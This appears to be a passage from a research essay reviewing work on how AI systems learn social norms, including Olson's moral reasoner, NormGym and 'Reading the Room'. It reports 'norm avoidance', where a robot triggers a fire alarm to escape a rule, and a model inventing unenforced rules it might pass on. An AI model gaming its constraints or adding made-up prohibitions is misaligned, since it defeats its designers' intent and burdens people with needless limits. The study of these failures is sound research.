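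Although hostile teachers cannot persuade the system that kicking dogs is good, they might get around the reasoner by persuading the system that kicking doesn't hurt dogs. If the system accepts factual claims from the same people who teach it norms, it would no longer infer that kicking dogs causes harm and would treat it as a matter of custom. Olson would presumably answer that a machine can check such claims with its own sensors, though this is easier for a kick than for, say, the long-term effects of a medicine.

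### The moral-conventional task

To test whether a system distinguishes moral norms from customs, Olson turned to the moral-conventional task. Psychologists give people short descriptions of misdeeds, some of them moral, such as a child hitting his brother, and others conventional, such as a boy going into the girls' bathroom. Olson lists five questions that they ask about each one:

- Is it OK to do this?
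- How bad is it, from 0 to 5?
- Why is it bad?
- If an authority said it was OK, would it be OK?
- Would it be OK in another place or at another time?

If an authority allows it, people tend to accept someone entering a bathroom that is normally off limits to them, but they still say that hitting is wrong. Psychologists disagree about when people begin to make this distinction. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people first see norms in terms of punishment, then in terms of what their society expects, and only later in terms of principles such as justice. Elliot Turiel argued that even young children can tell the two kinds of norm apart, because they can see that hitting hurts but can't tell who may enter a bathroom by looking at it.

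A more serious dispute is whether norms divide neatly into two kinds. Olson and Forbus mention a case from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, in which Brahmans believe that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. An outsider writing a questionnaire might well list this as a food custom, but the people who follow the rule justify it by the harm it prevents, just as others justify the rule against hitting. The psychologists Schein and Gray, whom Olson and Forbus also cite, explain moral judgements by perceived harm. On their account, where the line between the two kinds falls depends on what a person believes about the world, including about souls.

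The question about authority raises a different difficulty. Moral foundations theory, which draws on the beliefs of many cultures, counts loyalty, authority and sanctity as moral concerns alongside care and fairness. If someone thinks disobedience is itself immoral, an act they objected to on moral grounds may become acceptable to them once the authority permits it. Some norms also belong to both kinds. Driving on the right is an arbitrary custom, but where everyone else does so, driving on the left can kill someone.

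Olson's source studies sometimes disagreed about which misdeeds were moral violations, and where they did, he changed the labels to fit his premises. His test therefore measures how well the reasoner sorts acts by those premises, and a high score does not show that the premises sort acts correctly.

### The inverted world

Olson collected 133 descriptions of misdeeds from several studies and wrote down the norm that each one broke. After he removed duplicates, 34 moral and 75 conventional norms remained for testing. In the Normal World, he taught the system the norms as they stand. In the Inverted World, he reversed every evaluation, so that hitting people, talking back to teachers and eating with one's fingers all became obligatory. The Inverted World stands in for the question about authority, which asks a person to imagine that someone in charge allows the act. The system instead receives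 actual teachings that contradict the norm.

He ran the system with and without the moral reasoner and asked it about all 109 norms. The right answer was to reject the teaching for moral norms in the Inverted World but accept it for conventions, because the system should adapt to harmless customs, however odd.

| | With moral reasoner | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Normal World, all norms | 109 of 109 | 109 of 109 |
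| Inverted World, moral norms | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted World, conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The system could also trace its verdicts back to a premise, and for 26 of the 28 correct moral answers it reached the premise Olson expected. In one of the other two, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a restriction of freedom, which is also reasonable. The one convention it wrongly rejected was about talking back to a teacher. Its knowledge base linked talking back to harm, so the system called it impermissible although everyone in the Inverted World taught the opposite. Olson and Forbus had reported the same scores in 2023 with only five premises, so the two that Olson added later did not change the totals.

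The gap between 28 and 0 shows little, although Olson reports that the improvement is statistically significant. The version without the reasoner had to score 0, because it can only repeat what people teach it and all the moral teachings in the Inverted World were wrong. Its perfect score on conventions was equally inevitable.

The score of 28 is more informative because it shows how often the reasoner could connect a specific act with a general premise, but it probably overstates how well the reasoner would do elsewhere. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the existing knowledge base, including a rule that classes banishing someone because of a disability as discrimination. He also labelled the norms himself and used the whole collection for the test. The experiment therefore does not show how well the reasoner would handle acts for which nobody had prepared it. When the reasoner finds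 no connection between an act and a premise, it treats the act as a custom and follows the community.

Olson compared the system only with a version of itself. Other useful comparisons would be a plain list of forbidden acts, which might do as well on familiar misdeeds, and a learner that gives less weight to teachers who have proved unreliable. A current language model given the same seven premises in writing would also be useful, since nobody would need to enter each fact about the world by hand.

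### Duties to help and unjust prohibitions

All six of the reasoner's failures on moral norms were among the seven norms that rested on the duty to help. It got all 27 that rested on a prohibition right. If people in the Inverted World teach that one should not help an injured person, the system accepts it, so a care robot that learned from such teachers would leave an injured resident on the floor.

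The cause is that a general obligation, unlike a general prohibition, does not apply to every specific act it describes, so a duty to help does not imply a duty to help this injured person. Olson compares this to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which state exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgement. He suggests more specific premises, such as a duty to help someone who is unconscious. He also suggests having the system work out what would happen if nobody helped, so that it could recognise that leaving an injured person on the floor causes harm. The second idea is more promising, because a designer could not list every kind of emergency.

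The reasoner also can't reject unjust prohibitions, a weakness that the scores hide. To reject the norm that women should not work as mechanical engineers, it would have to derive that they may, which none of its seven premises can show because each one either forbids or requires something. Olson deliberately left out premises about what is optional so that the community could decide anything outside the moral sphere. As a result, the reasoner can stop people from teaching the system to do something harmful, but not from teaching it that something harmless is forbidden, which is the form many prejudices take. In the Normal World, the system with the moral reasoner scored 109 out of 109, which means that it agreed with the norm against women working as mechanical engineers.

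A designer might fix this by having the reasoner judge the enforcement of a norm as well as the behaviour it governs. Preventing a woman from working as an engineer restricts her freedom, which one of the premises forbids. But preventing a passenger from eating on the bus restricts his freedom too, so this test would reject nearly every convention that forbids something. The premise about unfairness is a better basis, since the bus rule applies to everyone and the rule against women working as engineers does not. The system would then need to know which differences between people justify different treatment, because some good rules also single people out, such as the rule that only qualified surgeons may operate.

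### Who chooses the premises

The most obvious objection to this approach is that it only shifts the choice of norms from the community to the designer. In 2022, Olson raised this objection to his own position by comparing the designer to God in divine command theory, which holds that acts are right because God commands them. A machine whose premises are correct only because a programmer entered them has also learned from testimony, though from a more privileged source. By the luck argument, its beliefs are safe only if the designer would not easily have chosen different premises.

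Olson replies that the premises are few and very abstract, so they depend less on any one society's outlook than thousands of specific teachings do. In his dissertation, he adds that whoever writes the premises should do so behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will hold in society. He concedes that he may have "parried such an objector" without disarming them.

More people will agree that harm is wrong than will agree on any list of specific rules, partly because the word "harm" leaves so much open. In Olson's system, the knowledge base determines what counts as harm. It classifies a dog as a kind of agent, for example. If it also classified a chicken as an agent, slaughtering one would harm an agent, and the system would presumably forbid it even in a community where nearly everyone eats chicken. Whoever classified the animals would then have settled a moral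 controversy without writing any moral premises. The link between talking back and harm similarly turned a school rule into a moral prohibition, apparently without anyone intending it.

Olson and Forbus accept that their approach will condemn some communities' moral beliefs. They want the system to reject the view of a group that considers suicide bombing a duty, which few people will object to. They also want it to disagree with the Brahmans about eating chicken after a funeral, though they allow that the Brahmans' rule could be a convention. In practice, the system would probably follow the rule because it would adopt the rule as a custom. The disagreement would affect its behaviour only if the community dropped the rule. The system would then drop it too, while a devout Brahman would not.

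The premises also allow no exceptions. Surgery involves cutting people, so the reasoner would forbid a surgeon to perform an operation that the patient wants and needs. Olson and Forbus think such contradictions are useful because they identify moral dilemmas, which a person could resolve or a system could settle by comparing degrees of harm. In his dissertation, Olson considers having the reasoner supply reasons for and against an act and leaving the judgement to a human. That is sensible for surgery, but a robot that has only seconds to decide whether to pull someone out of the way of a car can't wait for a human to judge.

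The objection doesn't defeat the approach, because every alternative also requires someone to choose. A designer who adds no premises has still chosen which people the system learns from. Developers who train language models on written principles choose those principles too. Olson considered giving a model carefully selected moral data before releasing it to learn from the public. He rejected this because hostile users could override what it had learned by feeding it millions of bad examples. Fixed premises withstand such pressure, and seven sentences are easier to examine and dispute than a large body of training data. For this advantage to be real, the designers would also have to publish the facts and rules about what counts as harm, since those decide most cases.

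### Letting stakeholders argue

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) offers a different way to decide which norms a system should act on. Alcaraz starts from norm-guided reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pursue their task while giving priority to the norms of their environment. He compares an agent without this guidance to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward and needs a Jiminy Cricket to advise him.

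In Alcaraz's system, the advisers represent stakeholders. In an earlier design that he builds on, these could be the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The advisers present arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a separate reasoning program determines which arguments hold up against the others. For example, one adviser might argue that a ban on speeding doesn't apply because there is a sick passenger in the car, and another that it applies again because the passenger has already reached the hospital. Writing out all these exceptions, and the exceptions to them, would be laborious for designers, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data.

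This deals with exceptions better than Olson's premises do. A patient's consent could count as an argument that the ban on harm does not apply to the surgeon. But the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies here and now, not whether it is a good norm. If they all share the prejudice against women engineers, none of them will argue against it. The designer also still has power over the outcome, by choosing the stakeholders instead of the premises.

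Exceptions also give the agent something to exploit. Alcaraz describes a problem he calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms instead of complying with them as its designer expected. For example, a hospital robot might be forbidden to rush through the corridors unless the fire alarm is ringing. If it earns more reward for faster deliveries, it could learn to set off the alarm so that the rule no longer applies. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance, which he compares to reward hacking. His tests distinguish cases in which the agent itself makes the norm lapse from those in which something else does.

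This trick doesn't work on Olson's premises, because they have no exceptions to trigger. A designer could therefore keep a few fixed prohibitions for serious harm and let stakeholders argue about everything else. The ban on harm would still need an exception for the surgeon, and the designer would have to make sure that the system could not create the conditions for that exception.

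## Testing whether a system has learned the norm or only the habit

Fixed prohibitions and arguing stakeholders are little help if the system has mistaken a common habit for a duty, or missed a duty that many people neglect. A test can expose such errors only if it includes cases where following the habit and following the norm lead to different answers, and the experiments described so far rarely do. Olson and Forbus mostly checked whether their system could repeat what single sentences had taught it. In Olson's Inverted World, the system received every evaluation in words, so it never had to infer from people's conduct which behaviour they enforce.

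### What a test must contain

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* showed that language models already predict everyday norms well, so a test on familiar norms may measure only memory. If such a model keeps quiet in a simulated library, the tester can't tell whether it learned this from the people there or from its training text. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing arbitrary rules, often called "silly rules", such as requiring everyone to leave by the left-hand door. Real communities also enforce many arbitrary rules, including dress codes and greeting rituals.

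A test that uses an invented rule also needs behaviours that are common but not required, and required behaviours that people often neglect. If everybody in the test obeyed the rule, a newcomer could pass by copying the majority, without learning that there was a rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* allows for neglected duties, because its definition of normative behaviour requires a regular pattern in the sanctions but not in the behaviour.

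The learner must also apply what it has learned in a new situation. Otherwise it could pass the test by memorising a route or phrase that happened to escape punishment.

### A four-item test

Suppose a learner watches 20 lunches in the canteen of an invented firm. At each one, it sees whether a diner does each of four things and whether anybody objects.

| Behaviour | Diners who did it | Objections when a diner did not | Correct answer |
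|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the cup over after drinking | 18 of 20 | 2 of 2 | Required |
| Sitting with one's back to the door | 18 of 20 | 0 of 2 | Not required |
| Knocking on the table before sitting | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 | Required |
| Humming on the way out | 6 of 20 | 0 of 14 | Not required |

The tester then moves the same people to another room with different furniture and asks the learner which of the four things it must do there. A learner that tracks only frequency has identical evidence about the cup and the seat, so it must give the same answer for both and will get one right. The same is true of knocking and humming. It therefore scores two out of four, no better than chance, wherever it sets the threshold for "common". It could have scored full marks on a test with only the cup and the humming.

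A learner that tracks objections can get all four right if it uses the proportion of omissions that drew an objection. The raw count would mislead it, since knocking drew 14 objections and the cup only two. The evidence about the cup also comes from only two omissions. If colleagues objected to only half of all omissions, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither drew an objection, and turning the cup over would look as optional as the choice of seat.

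The tester should also ask how many people do each behavior, because a learner that stored only the rules could not answer. A random guesser would get all four questions about rules right one time in 16, so the test needs many sets of four.

Some recent tests of language models already put separate questions about the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models whether it is right for an observer to report, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. Separate scores can reveal a weakness that a combined score would hide. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which tests predictions of how others react, models were worse at saying what should happen than what would happen. The average F1 score was 0.62 against 0.69 for reactions among people with strong ties, and 0.46 against 0.56 for weak ties. (The paper also quotes higher scores for the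 predictions of what would happen, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

The wording of the questions can determine whether a model gives different answers about what should happen and what is likely to happen. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asked models what outcome each person should get if the model were the sole decision maker, and what outcome that person was most likely to get in the real world. Deleting "should" barely changed the gap between the answers, because "sole decision maker" still showed that the first question was about what ought to happen. Deleting "likely" cut the gap for one model, GPT-OSS 120B, from 0.51 to 0.06. A tester who used only one wording might have thought a model understood the distinction when it was only responding to a word, or missed an understanding that a clearer question would have revealed.

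### NormGym

Questions can test a model's answers about a norm, but a newcomer to a real community has to find the norm and follow it while getting something done. Researchers call this ability normative competence. It involves noticing sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them and adjusting one's own behaviour.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, built a test of it as a grid world with ten layouts, such as a café, a bank and a library. The newcomer shares the space with other agents and has two goals, for example to reach the counter and then leave. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, which the newcomer has to discover. The norms come in four families:

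- **Access:** for example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- **Procedure:** for example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination:** for example, people must queue at the counter in a zigzag.
- **Allocation:** for example, people in orange shirts leave by the left door and people in green shirts by the bottom one.

Agents are physically able to break the norm. When one does, a red cross visible to everyone marks it for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm. Each goal earns only 10 points, so a single breach cancels the reward for the whole task.

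The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down its best guess at the norm and revising it along the way. Li and colleagues then freeze that guess and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. They arrange each episode so that the shortest path breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both goals without ever breaking the norm.

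It matters that a test requires the agent to complete its task as well as obey the norm, because an agent can obey nearly any rule by standing still. Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks by trial and error, one for each norm. One type of network completed every task in the café without penalties, but when breaches and collisions were penalised, its task score fell to 10.7 per cent and it spent more than half its steps waiting.

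| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in words | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

Four smaller models each had joint success below 5 per cent. The large models could do the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success roughly doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures occurred because it had not discovered the norm. The researchers did not report the same comparison for Claude Opus 5.

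Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks in the table. All the test episodes for a norm start from one learned guess, so the 150 episodes in each column are closer to 50 independent trials. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on queues and other coordination norms (66.7 per cent against 20.8) but worse on allocation norms (30.3 against 48.5).

The human figure is also easy to misread, because Li and colleagues report only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. If four people tried each norm and each had an independent 41 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed on 88 per cent of the norms. The result is therefore compatible with an average person doing no better than the strongest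 models.

### What the newcomers learned from

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge how closely each newcomer's guess matched the true norm at every step. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the newcomers kept breaking norms and being penalised. Guesses improved most after a newcomer broke a norm itself, less after it saw someone else penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others behave without penalty.

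In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody may move within six cells of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept its rule until it received a penalty that the rule could not explain. Unlike the child in the Texas Roadhouse, who noticed that nobody minded the peanut shells, the model did not infer from the lack of penalties that the moves were allowed.

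The way the researchers presented the evidence may account for part of this. According to the appendix, the prompt stated in words when the newcomer had been penalised, and the newcomer's memory recorded those steps, whereas a penalty for another agent appeared as a cross in the picture. The memory also covered only the last ten steps in full, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have had about 30 of the 173 moves in view at a time. Thirty harmless counterexamples should still have been enough for it to drop the rule. The participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence, though this is only their own account.

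A newcomer can also succeed with a poor idea of the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules in the newcomers' final guesses and labelled 43 per cent of those from Opus 5 as spurious, meaning that the true norm neither stated nor implied them. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described how to join the line and move forward, but added rules about leaving a particular way and avoiding several areas. Such unnecessary caution need not cause a breach, so it may not lower the success rate. But if the model told the next newcomer the rules, it would pass on prohibitions that nobody enforces.

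The researchers tried to teach the missing skill to a small model with 4 billion parameters, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. Before training, the model had no joint successes. The best method trained it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. After that training, it achieved joint success in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent). Training on judgements alone raised its accuracy at judging from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent but produced no joint successes. Even the best version hardly revised its guesses after watching other agents. The exercises transferred poorly in this small model, though larger models may respond differently.

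### Enforced rules and personal quirks

NormGym has one weakness as a test of whether a system has learned the norm or only the habit, because all but one of the background agents in the café plan their routes to comply with the norm. What the agents do and what they enforce therefore mostly coincide. NormGym has many cases like the cup in the canteen test and few like the seat or the knocking.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) added behaviour that the community does not enforce. (The two papers share two co-authors, Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield.) Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, joins two other language models as a newcomer to discuss exam questions. It gets more answers right when it can read the others' reasoning. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response."

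The 48 norms are arbitrary rules about wording or format, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, keeping a message under 30 words, or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer starts by only watching, then takes part more and more often.

A newcomer with nothing but a memory of earlier discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even when Claude Sonnet supplied the language model. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a separate module that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

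| Module | How it edits a message |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the message resemble earlier conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule from examples of compliant conversation, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares compliant messages with ones that met refusal, then applies the difference |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each of the other agents believes the rule to be, then combines the estimates |

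Direct Edit followed the norms most reliably, at about 61 per cent, although it includes no explicit statement of the norm. The language model used inside the module mattered as much as the module's design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for two smaller models.

Success also depended on the form of the norm. Adding a symbol or fixed phrase was fairly easy (61 per cent), but using a word an exact number of times was hard (17 per cent). With one of the smaller models, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time. These scores therefore reflect both the ability to find a norm and the ability to carry it out. The Contrastive module was further handicapped because its editing prompt specifies plain text "with no special characters", while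 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or emoji.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual background agents quirks that had no effect on whether anyone received a reply. One agent might write everything in lower case while another kept using exclamation marks. Newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. In one case the norm required only a lightning bolt, but the rule written by the Theory of Mind module also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two modules that look for signs of enforcement still copied quirks, though somewhat less than the others.

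Part of this is unsurprising, because Direct Edit's instructions are to match the communication patterns in the conversations, and a quirk is such a pattern. Infer + Edit receives only messages from agents who comply, so it has no refusals to learn from. But this doesn't explain the Theory of Mind module's results, because its instructions are to look for what every background message contains, which should rule out a quirk that belongs to one agent.

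The newcomer could also have run an experiment. If exactly one of four markers is required, it can send a message containing only two of them. A reply means that the required marker is one of those two, and a refusal means that it is one of the others. A second message containing only one of the two remaining candidates then identifies the required marker. The modules were not instructed to try this, and Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should include a check on whether a message would have been refused without a particular feature.

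In a final experiment, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, so that copying the quirks would leave less room for the rest of the message. A selective learner would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm, but accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply for nearly all modules and models, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of room. This is the most likely explanation, although the longer background messages may also have made the norm harder to spot.

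### How selective children are

Psychologists call the copying of visibly unnecessary actions over-imitation. An adult might tap a box with a feather before opening it, and a child who wants the toy inside will tap it too. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe how children who have watched such a demonstration often criticise a puppet that skips the step.

Wynn and colleagues say that children, unlike their newcomers, copy selectively, and cite *Rational over-imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016), which found that preschoolers copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a material cost. That finding suggests that a child would have dropped the sonnet.

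In other studies, children appear less selective. Zhao (2023) showed children how to stack materials that they could also exchange for marshmallows. When the demonstration had an explicit goal, such as building a tower, children kept to the goal even though they gave up significant rewards to do so. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested 89 preschoolers who had seen one person harm somebody and another help the victim. The children at first copied both people's unnecessary actions equally, and preferred the helper's way only after they learned that the task had more than one solution.

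People do not simply grow out of over-imitation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that it increased with age among 94 children from 5 to 8. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates among both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. One explanation it discusses is that people copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. A newcomer with only 50 questions to learn from may still be copying everything.

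Children may also put habit ahead of disapproval. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* set what a group did against a reaction to it and, according to its title, found that the group's actions had more influence. Children and language models therefore differ less than Wynn and colleagues suggest. Both can mistake a habit for a rule, although children sometimes respond to cost and the models apparently did not in this one set-up.

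### Why the two papers differ on distractors

Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant behaviour misleads a newcomer, and the results look more favourable. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time, then gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody penalised, either leaving by the same door or pausing after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. The researchers say it never mistook the habit for the norm.

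The test used norms that the model had already mastered, where it was least likely to go wrong. Even so, the model did worse on two norms that forbade using a door. According to the appendix, in one of these cases it treated the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. The main text's statement is true only in the narrow sense that the model did not propose pausing itself as the norm.

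Sanctions also give the newcomer different information in the two settings. A red cross marks one agent after one move, and the newcomer can see that agents who stop pausing get no cross. In the debates, "No response" applies to a whole message, which may differ from an acceptable one in many ways. The background agents there never break the norm, so the newcomer never sees anyone else sanctioned.

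The papers also define failure differently. Wynn and colleagues count every copied quirk. In NormGym, a newcomer that copied the pauses would lose a little time, but if it still completed its task without a breach, it would score a full success. The spurious rules that Opus 5 wrote down suggest that newcomers in NormGym also add unenforced rules to the real one, at least in what they believe. A fair comparison would require running the same models in both settings and counting copied habits the same way.

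### Telling and showing

GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent is good evidence for telling a machine a norm in words when somebody can state it. One sentence helped more than 200 steps of observation did. But the sentence was true, exact and complete, because the researchers had written the rule themselves. They had also told the model that the rule was a norm, so the model did not have to decide whether the speaker was giving an order, offering advice or reporting a habit.

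*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) finds that the word "should" makes language models more likely to judge something obligatory, and that the effect is stronger in models than in people. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is sensible advice, but a model may learn it as a duty. Teaching by example has an advantage here, because the examples would show that nobody is penalised for going without an umbrella.

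A teacher can combine the two by explaining a sanction when it happens. If the newcomer were told "No response, because your message has no lightning bolt", they would know which feature caused the refusal and could ignore the star. Neither paper includes this, though it would be easy to add to either and is closer to how a colleague would correct a new member of staff.

Neither study includes a required behaviour that most people neglect, such as knocking on the canteen table. NormGym's software already has an agent that ignores the norm, so the researchers could easily add such a behaviour by using more of these agents. Both studies also omit the question of how common a behaviour is, so a newcomer could score perfectly without recording frequency.

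The largest omission is disagreement within a community. In both studies, each community has a fixed norm and every breach draws the same response, so neither can show whether a newcomer would notice that a community is divided and estimate how many of its members object. Li and colleagues score each newcomer's guess against a single true norm, so they would have to change their scoring to give credit for such an estimate.
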